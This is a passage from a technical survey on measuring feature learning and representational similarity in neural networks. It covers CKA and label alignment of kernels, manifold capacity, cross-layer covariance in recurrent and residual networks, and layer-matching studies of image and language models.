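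Some networks need more than one number. Baglioni and colleagues need a ten-by-ten matrix for networks with ten outputs, and a matrix that reweights image positions for convolutional networks. The theory also fails when a network is deep and has many more inputs than neurons per layer. With 2.5 times as many inputs as neurons per layer and six or more hidden layers, the sampled errors stayed near the predicted values for a long time, then suddenly dropped below them. The drop was larger in bigger networks with the same ratio, so small network size does not explain it.

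### Why CKA can miss feature learning

*The Onset of Variance-Limited Behavior for Networks in the Lazy and Rich Regimes* (Atanasov, Bordelon and colleagues, 2022) used an obvious test for feature learning, the CKA between a network's tangent kernel before and after training, and found that it hardly varied between lazy and feature-learning networks. The paper did not measure H.

The tangent kernel records how training on one input changes the output on another. Its entry for x and x′ is

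Σ_θ (∂f(x)/∂θ)(∂f(x′)/∂θ),

where f is the output and the sum runs over all the weights θ. After a small gradient step on x′, the output on x changes in proportion to this entry. Suppose a network has one hidden layer and its readout divides by √N. The readout weights then contribute Φ(x, x′) to the tangent kernel, and the hidden weights contribute

(x·x′/D) × the average over neurons of a²φ′(z(x))φ′(z(x′)).

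In deeper networks, the tangent kernel is a sum with one term per layer of weights. Each term is the product of an activation kernel and a kernel of gradients, so the tangent kernel reflects both what the layers represent and how the output depends on them.

Atanasov's group trained ReLU networks to compute polynomials of one hidden direction in a ten-dimensional input. They varied the width from 30 to about 2,150 neurons, the training set from 30 to 10,000 inputs, and the output scale from strongly lazy to strongly feature-learning, and trained 400 networks for each combination. They then tried several measures on the tangent kernels:

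- The norm of the difference between the initial and final kernels mostly reflected how far the weights had moved, whether or not the movement had anything to do with the task.
- The same difference after scaling both kernels to norm 1 stayed remarkably flat across output scales and training set sizes, as did CKA.
- The alignment of the final kernel with the target values on test inputs rose clearly for small output scales and large training sets.

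The paper's printed formula for CKA has an extra square root in the denominator, which would make the score depend on the overall size of the kernels. But the difference between scaled kernels does not have this problem, and it was also flat.

Atanasov and colleagues explain the result by the task's low dimension. Only a few directions of the kernel align with it, and in their view CKA is too coarse because it counts all directions equally. Strictly speaking, CKA weights directions by their variance. A direction can still grow several times stronger without mattering much to the total, if there are many others. The linear network with one hidden layer shows how this happens in H. With the same 100 inputs and balanced labels as before, ‖y‖ is 10, and gradient descent gives:

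| γ₀ | Strength of the label pattern | CKA with H before training | Label alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 1.4 | 0.999 | 0.14 |
| 0.3 | 3.2 | 0.98 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 30 | 0.41 | 0.95 |

At γ₀ = 0.3, label alignment has tripled while CKA has fallen by only 0.02. In general, if the label pattern grows from strength 1 to s and the other directions stay at strength 1, CKA falls by about (s − 1)²/(2P) as long as s is well below √P, while label alignment rises to about s/√P. With P = 10,000 inputs and s = 10, label alignment rises tenfold, from 0.01 to 0.10, and CKA is still 0.996.

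CKA does fall once the label pattern makes up a large part of the kernel, as in the last two rows. A low CKA between the start and end of training therefore shows that the kernel changed, but a high CKA doesn't rule out feature learning.

### Change in the kernel or movement toward the task?

These results fit two definitions of feature learning. A network learns features under the first if training changes its hidden kernels, and under the second if training moves those kernels toward the task. CKA with the initial kernel measures the change, and the increase in label alignment measures the movement toward the task. In the linear networks above, both occur together because the only change is the label term, but in general kernels can change without moving toward the task.

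Let v be another balanced pattern of +1 and −1 on the same 100 inputs, uncorrelated with the labels, such as whether a photograph has a light or a dark background. If training changes the kernel from I to I + 0.1vvᵀ, its CKA with the initial kernel is 0.74, the same as for I + 0.1yyᵀ, but label alignment falls from 0.10 to 0.07. The kernel has changed a lot, and the network has learned something about its inputs, but it has not learned the distinction in the labels.

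Label alignment can also be high without feature learning by either definition. If the inputs already form two tight clusters that match the labels, the untrained network has high label alignment, and a lazy network can keep it without changing its kernels. To use label alignment as evidence of feature learning, one therefore has to compare its value after training with the value for the same network before training.

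Label alignment can also fail to show a gain. If training changes the covariance from I to I + yyᵀ + 10vvᵀ, the label pattern becomes 101 times as strong, but the background pattern becomes 1,001 times as strong. Label alignment stays at 0.10, although a linear readout can ignore the background and separate the classes as easily as if the background had not grown.

The result also depends on the formula. Atanasov's group divided by the trace of the kernel instead of its norm, which gives the share of the total variance that lies along the labels. For the input and two hidden layers of the first example, this share is 0.01, 0.10 and 0.505, whereas the cosines are 0.10, 0.74 and 0.995. Using labels of 0 and 1 instead of −1 and +1 would lower the uncentred cosine of the last layer from 0.995 to 0.50. Centring both the kernel and the labels removes this difference and gives the CKA between the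 layer and the labels.

The most informative way to compare networks is therefore to measure the change in centred label alignment on held-out inputs, together with the CKA between each network's kernels before and after training. If CKA is low but label alignment hasn't risen, the next step is to use the leading eigenvectors of the centred H to find the pattern that has grown.

### Manifold capacity

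Chou, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy*, propose instead to measure how easily a readout can separate the classes. For each class, they define a manifold that contains the responses to all its inputs and every point between those responses. They then label each class +1 or −1 at random, project the manifolds onto a random n-dimensional subspace, and check whether a hyperplane through the origin separates the two groups of classes. A larger n makes separation easier. Manifold capacity is the number of classes divided by the value of n at which separation becomes likely.

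(The formula they print adds up the probabilities of success over n and divides the number of classes by the total, which would make capacity fall as separation gets easier. Adding up the probabilities of failure gives the quantity they describe.)

Capacity depends on the spread of each class and on the number of directions in which it spreads. Their approximation is

capacity ≈ (1 + 1/R²)/D,

where R is the radius of a cloud relative to the distance of its centre from the origin, and D is here its effective dimension. With R = 1 and D = 10, capacity is 0.2. Halving the radius raises it to 0.5, and halving the dimension instead raises it to 0.4.

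Capacity depends only on the uncentred kernel and the class labels, because the kernel determines the points up to a rotation and a random projection has no preferred direction. But capacity is much less sensitive than CKA to a strong irrelevant pattern like the background in the example above. Such a pattern requires at most one extra dimension, however strong it is, because the hyperplane can contain its direction.

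To compare the measures, Chou and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer on artificial clouds of points and varied the output scale, which they used as the ground truth for the degree of feature learning. They judged that capacity distinguished the settings better than accuracy, the change in the weights, or the label alignment of either the tangent kernel or the hidden layer. In a second experiment, they varied the dimension of the input clouds, which changed the quality of the features before training. Ranking the untrained networks by the label alignment of the hidden layer gave the wrong order.

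They also prove, for a network with one hidden layer and a fixed random readout, that capacity after one gradient step increases with the size of the step, and that test accuracy increases with capacity. The proof covers only the first step. The experimental comparison assumes that the output scale is the true measure of feature learning, but a measure that follows this scale closely need not be the best measure of what a network has learned about a task. In recurrent networks, for instance, Chou's group found that networks with different starting weights began with different capacities and ended with about the same capacity, so the size of the increase was a poor guide to the final features.

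The radius and dimension of the classes add detail that a single score leaves out. As the networks on artificial clouds moved from lazy to moderate feature learning, both shrank. With stronger feature learning, the dimension kept shrinking but the radius grew again. In VGG-11, a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, the geometry kept changing long after training and test accuracy had levelled off. The classes first contracted, then their arrangement became more aligned, and later they moved apart.

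Feature learning on one task can also make a layer less useful for another. Chou's group took the last hidden layer of networks trained on CIFAR-10 and fitted a new linear readout to CIFAR-100, which has 100 other classes. Moderate feature learning improved accuracy on the new classes, but very strong feature learning reduced it drastically, even though accuracy on CIFAR-10 kept improving. In VGG-11, the CIFAR-100 classes had become wider relative to their centres' distance from the origin, while in ResNet-18 they had spread into more dimensions.

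## When can two layers be compared neuron by neuron?

H records which inputs a layer treats as alike, but not which neurons it uses to do so. To compare the neurons themselves, take two layers of equal width N with preactivations Z₁ and Z₂ on the same inputs. Multiply the preactivation of each neuron in one layer by that of the neuron with the same number in the other, and average over neurons. The result is the cross-layer covariance,

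Z₁ᵀZ₂/N.

This matrix has one row and one column per input, like H, and it equals H if the two layers are identical. It differs from C(A, B), the neuron cross-covariance in the formula for CKA, because C(A, B) pairs every neuron of one layer with every neuron of the other.

Suppose one layer has two neurons with the patterns u₁ and u₂ from the earlier examples, and another has the same patterns in reverse order. Their kernels are equal, so their CKA is 1. But if we list each layer's preactivations neuron by neuron, the cosine between the two lists is 0, because u₁ and u₂ are uncorrelated. The Procrustes cosine, which allows one layer to be rotated before the comparison, is 1.

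### Why independent weights remove the covariance

In an untrained feedforward network, each layer has its own random weights. The preactivation of neuron 7 in the second layer is a weighted sum of the first layer's activations, and its weights are as likely to be negative as positive, whatever neuron 7 of the first layer does. The product of the two neurons' preactivations therefore averages to zero. In a layer of finite width N, the entry for inputs x and x′ varies around zero with a standard deviation of √(H₁(x, x)H₂(x′, x′)/N), or 0.022 for preactivations of variance 1 and a width of 2,000. The kernels of the two layers can still be almost the same, as in the untrained ReLU network whose first two layers had a CKA of 0.999.

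Segadlo, Epping and colleagues (2021), in *Unified field theoretical approach to deep and recurrent neuronal networks*, confirmed this in 100 random ReLU networks with 30 hidden layers of 2,000 neurons each. The cross-layer covariance vanished when each layer had its own biases. When all layers shared the same biases, it equalled the variance of the biases, 0.2.

Training makes the weights of different layers depend on each other, but a symmetry can keep the cross-layer covariance near zero. If the nonlinearity is odd (φ(−z) = −φ(z)), as in a tanh or linear network, flipping the signs of a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights flips its preactivation but leaves the network's output unchanged. If the starting weights are symmetric around zero, training produces both versions equally often, so the covariance with any other layer averages to zero over training runs. In a single wide network,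 this covariance is of order 1/√N. With ReLU, the neurons can only be reordered, so the covariance averages to the product of the two layers' mean preactivations, which need not be zero after training.

This argument does not hold for a recurrent network, which feeds its activations back into itself through the same weight matrix W at every time step. Unrolled in time, it is a deep feedforward network whose layers all have the same weights. Flipping the sign of a neuron therefore flips it at every step, so the product of its values at any two steps does not change.

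Layers that share weights can still have zero covariance. Segadlo and colleagues prove that different time steps of a very wide, untrained recurrent network are uncorrelated if the nonlinearity is odd, the input arrives only at the start, and there are no biases. With ReLU, they are correlated. If the weights have variance 2/N, two time steps whose predecessors were uncorrelated have a correlation of 0.32, because the recursion for pairs of inputs also applies to pairs of time steps. A covariance between the time steps of a trained ReLU network is therefore evidence of learning only if it exceeds that of an untrained copy.

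### Recurrent and feedforward networks after training

Bauer and colleagues worked out what feature learning adds. They train both kinds of network by gradient descent with noise and weight decay, and collect the preactivations of all time steps and inputs in one large kernel,

H(t, x; t′, x′) = (1/N) Σᵢ zᵢ(t, x) zᵢ(t′, x′).

The blocks with t = t′ are the ordinary kernels of the layers, and the blocks with t ≠ t′ are the cross-layer covariances. In the adaptive kernel theory, a recurrent network and a network with separate weights in each layer differ in a single operation. Random weights turn the activation kernel between steps t − 1 and t′ − 1 into a covariance of preactivations between steps t and t′. A recurrent network does this for every pair of steps. When each layer has its own weights, a mask sets the blocks with t ≠ t′ to zero.

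They tested this on recurrent and feedforward linear networks with 2,048 neurons and seven hidden steps, trained to sort four orthogonal inputs into two classes. The input entered at the first step, and the label applied only to the final output. With a weak learning signal, the two networks had the same kernels, and different steps were uncorrelated in both. With a strong signal, the recurrent network's steps aligned with each other, while the feedforward network's steps stayed uncorrelated. The last step's kernel had the same class blocks in both networks and differed only in scale, so comparing the last layers with CKA would hardly have distinguished the two networks.

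The strength of the learning signal is

λ = y²/(v w^(T−2) u).

Here y is the target, T is the step at which the output appears, and u/D, w/N and v/N² are the variances of the input, recurrent and readout weights before training. For inputs with x·x = D, the denominator is N times the variance of an untrained network's output. A large λ therefore means the targets are large for weights with these variances.

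The paper derives the critical value λ* = 8 for a linear network with T = 4, one input and no label noise. T = 4 is the shortest sequence length at which the network uses W more than once. The researchers know of no explicit formula for longer sequences, but they find the same kind of transition numerically. It also occurs with a sigmoid-shaped nonlinearity.

For T = 4 and u = v = w = 1, one can solve their equations completely. Below the threshold, each step multiplies the variance by the same factor r in both networks, with r⁴ − r³ = λ. This is the equation that Lauditi's group found for feedforward networks with three hidden layers, with λ in place of γ₀². At λ = 8 the factor is 2, so the variances are 2, 4 and 8. Above the threshold, the steps of the recurrent network have these correlations:

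| λ | Steps 1 and 2 | Steps 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| 16 | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| 32 | 0.44 | 0.74 |
| 80 | 0.56 | 0.85 |

In the feedforward network, all of them are zero at every λ. (The paper's own approximation near the threshold omits some terms and gives a weaker alignment.)

Alignment allows smaller weights because, when the three steps use the same direction, a single component of W can amplify the signal twice. If the directions are unrelated, W needs one component to turn the first direction into the second and another to turn the second into the third. However, far fewer settings of the weights have aligned directions, so alignment is more likely only when the labels require strong amplification.

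The same reasoning explains why Bauer's group saw an outlier eigenvalue appear in the weights W together with the alignment. The eigenvalues of a large random matrix fill a disc in the complex plane, and a strong component that maps a direction onto itself adds an eigenvalue outside that disc. The matrices of the feedforward network map each direction to an unrelated one, which doesn't produce an outlier.

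The alignment had little effect on the predictions for this task, because the output depends only on the last step. Alignment matters when the network has to produce a sequence. A second experiment used a sine wave as the target, which a recurrent network can generate by rotating its state through a fixed angle at each step. Only some steps had targets during training. The recurrent network needed fewer targets to reproduce the whole wave, whereas the feedforward network, which also had an output at every layer, returned values near zero wherever it had no target.

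The kernel between steps accounts for this. The prediction at a step without a target is a weighted sum of the targets at other steps, and the weights depend on the covariance between the steps. In the feedforward network this covariance is zero, so a target at one step does not affect the prediction at another. The recurrent network can even link two steps through a third. If step 3 is related to step 2 and step 2 to step 1, a target at step 1 affects the prediction at step 3. A feedforward network could represent the same solution by making all its weight matrices equal, but nothing in its training favours that.

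### Layers that add to a shared vector

Residual connections give layers common coordinates even when the layers don't share weights. In Kawase and Ota's simplified residual network, what each block adds to a neuron's preactivation averages to zero before training, whatever the earlier layers contain. The expected covariance between a layer and any later one therefore equals the earlier layer's H, whereas in a plain network it would be zero. For a single input, the correlation is the square root of the ratio of the earlier layer's variance to the later layer's, so it is still 0.71 after the variance has doubled.

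Transformers, the networks behind most language models, work the same way. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes the residual stream, a vector for each piece of text. Every component reads this vector and then adds its result to it, so a direction in the vector can be meaningful at many depths.

The common numbering covers only the layers that a skip connection joins. *Optimizing Mode Connectivity via Neuron Alignment* (2020) points out that one can't reorder the units at one end of such a connection without reordering those at the other. To match two copies of the image network ResNet32, the paper therefore uses one ordering for all the joined layers within a group of blocks. The layers inside the blocks each get a separate ordering, and comparing them neuron by neuron is no more meaningful than in a plain network.

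*Tracing Representation Progression* (2024) compares nine-layer networks with and without residual connections on handwritten digits. In the networks without residual connections, a layer could have a high CKA with the last layer even though its direct cosine similarity and classification accuracy did not match. The paper attributes this mismatch to rotation between layers, which CKA ignores. According to *Why Geometric Continuity Emerges in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), earlier work found that the directions that successive residual blocks respond to most strongly are aligned, and that this alignment disappears without residual connections.

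A high direct cosine between neighbouring residual layers is weak evidence that they do similar things. In the OPT language models, *Deja Vu* (2023) found a cosine close to 1 between the vectors before and after a block, but close to 0 between the vector before the block and what the block added, which was much shorter. If the addition is perpendicular to the original vector and a tenth as long, the cosine between the vectors before and after the block is 0.995, whatever the block computed. Comparing the additions avoids this problem.

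A shared vector also doesn't force the network to keep a concept in the same direction. For 17 concepts in 29 language models, *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) compared each concept's direction where it first became detectable with its direction where it faded. The average cosine was 0.285, whereas estimation error alone would have left it near 0.97. The exact figure depends on how the method divides the layers into regions, since a direction has fewer layers in which to change when the region is narrow.

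### Aligning separately trained networks

The neurons of two networks trained from different random weights have no common numbering, even if both networks are residual. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) describes how one can rotate a transformer's whole residual stream and adjust the neighbouring weights so that the network still computes the same function. However, Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* reports that individual coordinates do have special significance in trained transformers, and tentatively attributes this to the Adam optimizer, which scales the updates separately for each dimension. But this doesn't tell us which coordinates of the two networks correspond.

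The remedy is to align the layers before comparing them. This means finding the rotation or reflection Q that brings QZ₁ as close as possible to Z₂, which is the same Q used in the Procrustes score, and applying it to everything in the first network that uses the coordinates of Z₁.

Guth and Ménard (2024), in *On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs*, used such a rotation to compare weights. If Q maps the activations of the first network onto those of the second, then a neuron with weights w in the first network's next layer computes the same function of the input as a neuron with weights Qw in the second's. They trained variants of the convolutional network VGG-11 that had fixed spatial filters and learned only the mixing of channels. For each layer they computed the covariance of the weights over neurons, reduced the sampling noise, and compared the aligned covariances of two networks.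 On their scale, 0 is the similarity between a covariance and a randomly rotated copy of itself, and 1 is its similarity to an estimate from a fresh sample of neurons.

In two networks trained on CIFAR-10, the leading eigenvectors of the second-layer weight covariances looked unrelated before the alignment and matched closely after it. The first layer needs no alignment because both networks receive the same pixels.

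On small versions of the ImageNet photographs, networks trained on the true labels from different random starts learned similar weights. Networks trained on random labels also resembled each other up to the fifth layer, even when the random labels differed. But the similarity between a network trained on true labels and one trained on random labels was only about 0.2. Networks trained on separate sets of ImageNet classes shared much of their early layers and less of their later ones. A general failure of the alignment method can't explain the low score between true and random labels, because the same procedure found high similarity in other comparisons.

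A single rotation can also relate language models that were trained on different languages, with none in common. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) rotated an English model's representations onto a French model's. At the eighth layer, the French representation nearest to a rotated English one was its correct counterpart 98.1% of the time, far more often than without the rotation.

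Comparing two layers neuron by neuron requires a one-to-one matching between their neurons, which may not exist. A rotation matches directions instead, because each rotated coordinate is a weighted sum of many neurons. In the model of Guth and colleagues, the neurons of two wide networks are separate random samples from one population, so the layers agree up to a rotation even though no neuron has an exact match in the other network.

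The rotation is also flexible enough to make unrelated layers look alike. For two layers of 1,000 independent Gaussian neurons and 100 inputs, the best rotation gives a cosine of about 0.97. One should therefore fit the rotation on some inputs and measure the agreement on others. Guth and colleagues did this with image networks of increasing width, comparing each with a wide reference network. The alignment error on test images fell with width in most layers, but in the last few layers of a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet it remained about as large as the activations.

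## How similar are the layers of trained image and language models?

Few measurements on trained networks use preactivations alone. Studies of image networks mostly compare activations, and studies of language models compare residual-stream states. A residual-stream state is not an activation, because no nonlinearity acts directly on it, but it isn't the weighted sum of a particular neuron either. Most of the numbers below therefore describe quantities closely related to H, not H itself.

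### The order in which layers settle

In 2017, Raghu and colleagues used SVCCA to follow a convolutional and a residual network through training on CIFAR-10. They compared the activations of every layer at many points in training with those of every layer at the end. Layers nearer the input reached their final form earlier, except for the very top layers. Morcos and colleagues later found the same order in recurrent networks trained on text. Raghu's group used the finding to design a training method that stops updating layers in order, starting with those nearest the input. This saved computation and appeared to improve accuracy on new images.

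However, a layer that barely changes during training also appears to settle early, so the bottom-up order may partly reflect how little the lower layers had to change. Freezing them early would do no harm in that case either.

Raghu's group also tested how many directions a layer needs to preserve accuracy. In a fully connected layer of 512 neurons, keeping only the top 25 directions that SVCCA found by comparing two separately trained networks gave nearly the same accuracy as the whole layer. Random neurons and the most active neurons both required far more dimensions to reach that accuracy. The test did not include an untrained network as a baseline. The useful directions were also spread across many neurons, since keeping 100 neurons gave lower accuracy than keeping the first 20 directions.

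### Matching layers across random starts

If two networks of one design differ only in their random starting weights, each layer of the first should resemble the corresponding layer of the second more than any other. Kornblith and colleagues used this as a test of the scores themselves. They trained ten convolutional networks with ten layers each on CIFAR-10 and counted how often the most similar layer, judged by activations, was the corresponding one:

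| Score | Correct matches |
|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 99.3% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% |
| Numerator of CKA alone | 22.2% |
| SVCCA, mean squared correlation | 15.1% |
| Projection-weighted CCA | 11.1% |
| SVCCA, mean correlation | 9.9% |
| CCA, mean correlation | 1.4% |

SVCCA and projection-weighted CCA did little better than guessing, which would be right about one time in ten. Changing the SVCCA cut-off did not help. This undermines using an average SVCCA score to tell layers apart, but not the finding that 25 shared directions suffice for the task. But in transformers, where all layers have the same width, every score matched layers better than chance, and CCA did about as well as CKA.

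Kornblith's group included untrained networks as a control. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 and networks trained on CIFAR-100 had similar early layers, whichever image set the researchers used for the comparison. Both were much less similar to the untrained networks. The similarity therefore depended on training, even though the networks had learned different classes.

Wider networks resembled each other more, and CKA approached 1 as the width increased, first in the early layers. Theory predicts this for wide networks, but small-sample bias in the uncorrected score that Kornblith's group used could have the same effect. Networks generally scored higher against others of their own width, which suggests that the bias was not the main cause, because it would have made every network score highest against the widest one.

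CKA also showed that a network was too deep. When Kornblith's group repeated each layer eight times, more than half of the layers became very similar to the last one. Linear classifiers trained on each layer stopped improving in accuracy less than halfway through the network, which confirmed that the later layers added little.

### Networks that generalize and networks that memorize

A large network can fit labels assigned at random, but only by memorizing its training images. Morcos and colleagues (2018) trained five networks on CIFAR-10 with the true labels and five with a single shared set of random labels. All ten reached nearly zero training loss. The researchers averaged each filter's activations over image positions and used projection-weighted CCA to compare the networks on the training images.

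In the early layers, all pairs of networks were equally similar. In the later layers, the generalizing networks resembled each other more than the memorizing networks did. Two memorizing networks that had learned exactly the same labels were no more alike than a memorizing and a generalizing network. Even the generalizing networks differed clearly from each other in their later layers.

The comparison did not include untrained networks. Morcos's group attributes the agreement in early layers to edge detectors that a network needs for any labelling, but the shared images and design could also produce some of it. Guth and Ménard's comparison of weights agrees only in part, because it found little similarity between networks trained on true labels and those trained on random labels.

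Umar and Laio (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, replaced the contrast between true and random labels with two continuous quantities. In their simplest case, the label of an input x is w·x plus random noise, where the true weights w are the rule to be learned. Two linear networks, each with one hidden layer, train on separate samples of n inputs with d dimensions. The two quantities are α = n/d and the signal-to-noise ratio S, which is the variance of the true weights divided by the variance of the noise.

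Training from small initial weights makes every hidden neuron's preactivation a multiple of the same weighted sum of the inputs. The hidden layers of the two networks therefore agree as closely as these two sums correlate over new inputs. The correlation is

ρ = S/(S + 1/(α − 1)) for α > 1,

ρ = αS/(S + 1/(1 − α)) for α < 1.

The S in the numerator comes from the rule, which both networks learn, and the second term in the denominator comes from the noise, which each network fits separately. Near α = 1, the training inputs hardly vary along some directions. A network needs a very large weight to fit the noise along such a direction, so the noise term grows without limit. Below α = 1, each network learns the rule only along the n directions that its inputs span, and two random samples share a fraction α of these directions.

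Umar and Laio did not use CKA, because they wanted a measure that also works when a representation is strongly curved. Their score measures how much knowing that two inputs are close neighbours in one network narrows down the rank of their distance in the other. But the hidden layers of these linear networks vary in only one direction, so linear CKA is simply ρ²:

| Samples per input dimension (α) | CKA at S = 1 | CKA at S = 5 |
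|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.96 |

More signal always increases agreement, but more data can reduce it. Agreement is lowest at the interpolation threshold, where the network has just enough capacity to fit its training set exactly. Simulations with 200 input dimensions matched the theory. ReLU networks had a similar minimum where the number of samples roughly equalled the number of weights, though some agreement remained. Networks with the same test error could have different S, so agreement did not simply follow test error.

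The same pattern appeared in the second-to-last layer of convolutional networks trained on separate subsets of CIFAR-10, where the noise came from giving some images random labels. However, the networks in each pair started from the same initial weights, so an untrained control pair would have agreed perfectly. Some of the agreement at small sample sizes may be left over from this shared start.

This theory does not explain why the memorizing networks differed in the experiment by Morcos's group, because those networks all fitted the same noise. In the linear model, two networks trained on the same data, with more samples than input dimensions, would end up with the same weighted sum. The differences between the memorizing networks must therefore have come from their random starting weights and from chance during training.

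### Blocks of near-identical layers

Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020), in *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, found that layer matching fails in very large image networks. They trained residual networks with 14 to 164 layers and up to ten times the standard width on CIFAR-10, and computed linear CKA, corrected for small samples, between all pairs of layers. They included every intermediate stage, before and after each nonlinearity, so this is one of the few studies that cover both preactivations and activations.

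In small networks, similarity changed gradually with depth. In very wide or deep networks, a long block of consecutive layers, mostly in the last two thirds of the network, had almost the same kernel. These blocks depended on the network's size relative to the training set, so narrower networks also developed them when trained on less data. They also appeared in networks without residual connections. Each training run produced a block, but the blocks from different runs were highly dissimilar. Layers outside the blocks still resembled each other across runs.

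The layers in a block shared one direction that accounted for most of their variance, and removing that direction nearly eliminated the block. In *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (2022), the same researchers, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, traced the direction to a small group of images with unusually large activations. These images had blue backgrounds in one run of a 164-layer network and white backgrounds in another. When the researchers left out the 10% of images most extreme along the direction, the block vanished in all three runs they examined. In one run, leaving out 1% was enough.

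A calculation shows how so few images can do this. Suppose 10 of 1,000 images shift a layer's response by 100 units along one direction. This direction then has variance 100² × 0.01 × 0.99 = 99. Let the layer have 50 other directions with variance 1 each, and let a second layer share the strong direction but be unrelated in all the others. The CKA of the two layers is

99²/(99² + 50) = 0.995.

Without the ten images, it is 0. If a second training run singles out ten different images, the CKA between the two runs is about 0.0001, even though each run has its own block.

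To test the explanation, Nguyen and colleagues made images of a single colour. Solid blue strongly activated the network that favoured blue backgrounds, and solid white did not. The other network showed the reverse. Randomly changing the colours of the training images weakened the blocks, and a penalty on the dominant direction removed them without reducing test accuracy.

A high CKA inside a block therefore reflects only a few images, and one should recompute the score without the inputs that have the largest responses. The layers in a block were still partly redundant. In the 2020 study, Nguyen and colleagues found that linear classifiers improved little from one layer of a block to the next, and that deleting parts of the network's middle stage hardly affected accuracy when a block was present. Neither result relies on CKA, since both measure performance on the task directly.

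### Language models at corresponding depths

The image studies mostly compared networks of the same family. Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, compared 24 open language models from five companies, with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They ran 2,048 web texts through each model and recorded the residual-stream state at the last token (a word or part of a word) after every block. They scored pairs of layers by the share of each input's nearest neighbours that the two layers had in common, again using ten neighbours per input, so about 0.5% would match by chance.

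For one text about ice climbing, layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B had seven of their ten nearest neighbours in common. Layer 30 of the Llama model and layer 40 of the Gemma model had six in common. But layers 10 and 30 of the Llama model had none in common. Many of the neighbours at the earlier layers ended with an invitation to follow someone on Twitter, which may explain why both models grouped them. Wolfram and Schein found no such explanation for the neighbours at the later layers.

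For every pair of models, layers at the same proportion of total depth had more neighbours in common than other pairs of layers did. The best matches were about as good in the middle of the networks as at either end. The early layers of Llama-3.1-70B (80 layers) corresponded almost one to one with those of Mistral-7B (32 layers), while many of Llama's middle layers corresponded to a few of Mistral's.

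Neighbouring layers of a model resemble each other, so the entries in a table of layer similarities are not independent. To account for this, the researchers shuffled the table in blocks of five by five layers and measured how often the tendency for layers at corresponding depths to be more similar was as strong in a shuffled table as in the real one. The largest p-value for any pair of models was 0.005. The same tendency appeared with film reviews, and weakly when one model was given English texts and the other their German translations.

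This test shows that the match follows depth, but it does not show that training produced the match. Testing that would require untrained models. Theory predicts no such pattern in a very wide, untrained ReLU network without biases. The correlation between two inputs in each layer is an increasing function of their correlation in the layer below, so every input keeps the same nearest neighbours in every layer. Untrained transformers could behave differently because they also mix information between tokens, which this theory leaves out.

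### The covariance spectrum during language-model training

A single model can be followed through training without a partner. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, recorded the final layer's state at the last token of 15,000 web texts and computed its neuron covariance C at many points in training. They summarized the eigenvalues by an effective rank,

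RankMe = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the i-th eigenvalue's share of the total variance. Like the participation ratio, it is a soft count of directions. For the small network at the start, whose eigenvalues have shares of 0.75 and 0.25, RankMe is 1.75 and the participation ratio is 1.6.

In the OLMo-2 and Pythia models, the error fell almost steadily during pretraining, but RankMe went down, up and down again:

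1. While the learning rate was still rising, the states collapsed onto a few directions.
2. RankMe then grew two- to threefold. Over the same period, the Pythia models' predictions came to match the frequencies of short word sequences in the training text more closely.
3. Variance then concentrated in the strongest directions again. This match stopped improving, and accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, rose sharply.

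The sequence appeared in models from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, and also in intermediate layers. In the OLMo-2 model with 7 billion parameters, further expansion and compression followed late in training. The researchers reproduced the three phases in a small linear model where some tokens were much more common than others and the layer had fewer dimensions than there were tokens. When either condition was missing, the rank only grew and levelled off. They call their findings on the language models primarily correlational, so the compression may not be what improved the answers.

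The strongest directions were not the most important for the task. When Li and colleagues kept only the top ten in the larger OLMo-2 model, accuracy on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, dropped from 97% to 16%. Removing the top directions instead had little effect. CKA may therefore mislead, because it mostly reflects the strongest directions. By contrast, 25 directions were enough for CIFAR-10, where the network only has to choose between ten classes.

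They studied the stages after pretraining in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from the Tülu project. Supervised fine-tuning on example answers raised RankMe, as did direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions then lowered it. Afterwards, the model solved more competition problems within 16 attempts but fewer within 256, so the drop in rank coincided with less varied answers. But each stage started from the previous one in a single model, so the effect of a method cannot be separated from its place in the sequence.

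### Base models and their post-trained versions

RankMe alone doesn't show whether a later version of a model groups the same inputs together. Several studies from 2026 therefore compute CKA layer by layer between a base model and its post-trained version on the same texts. The base model is the reference, and an untrained network would add little information.

Fine-tuning changes the last layers most. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that in the 32-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model, the CKA between the base and fine-tuned versions stays above 0.98 up to layer 56, then falls to about 0.94 at the final layer. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) compared the hidden states of individual tokens in four models and found that, on every task, the largest changes were in roughly the last tenth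 of the layers.

The result also depends on the input text. When Wolfram and Schein gave web text to the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-9B, corresponding layers matched at all depths, but with prompts containing instructions, the later layers had far fewer neighbours in common.

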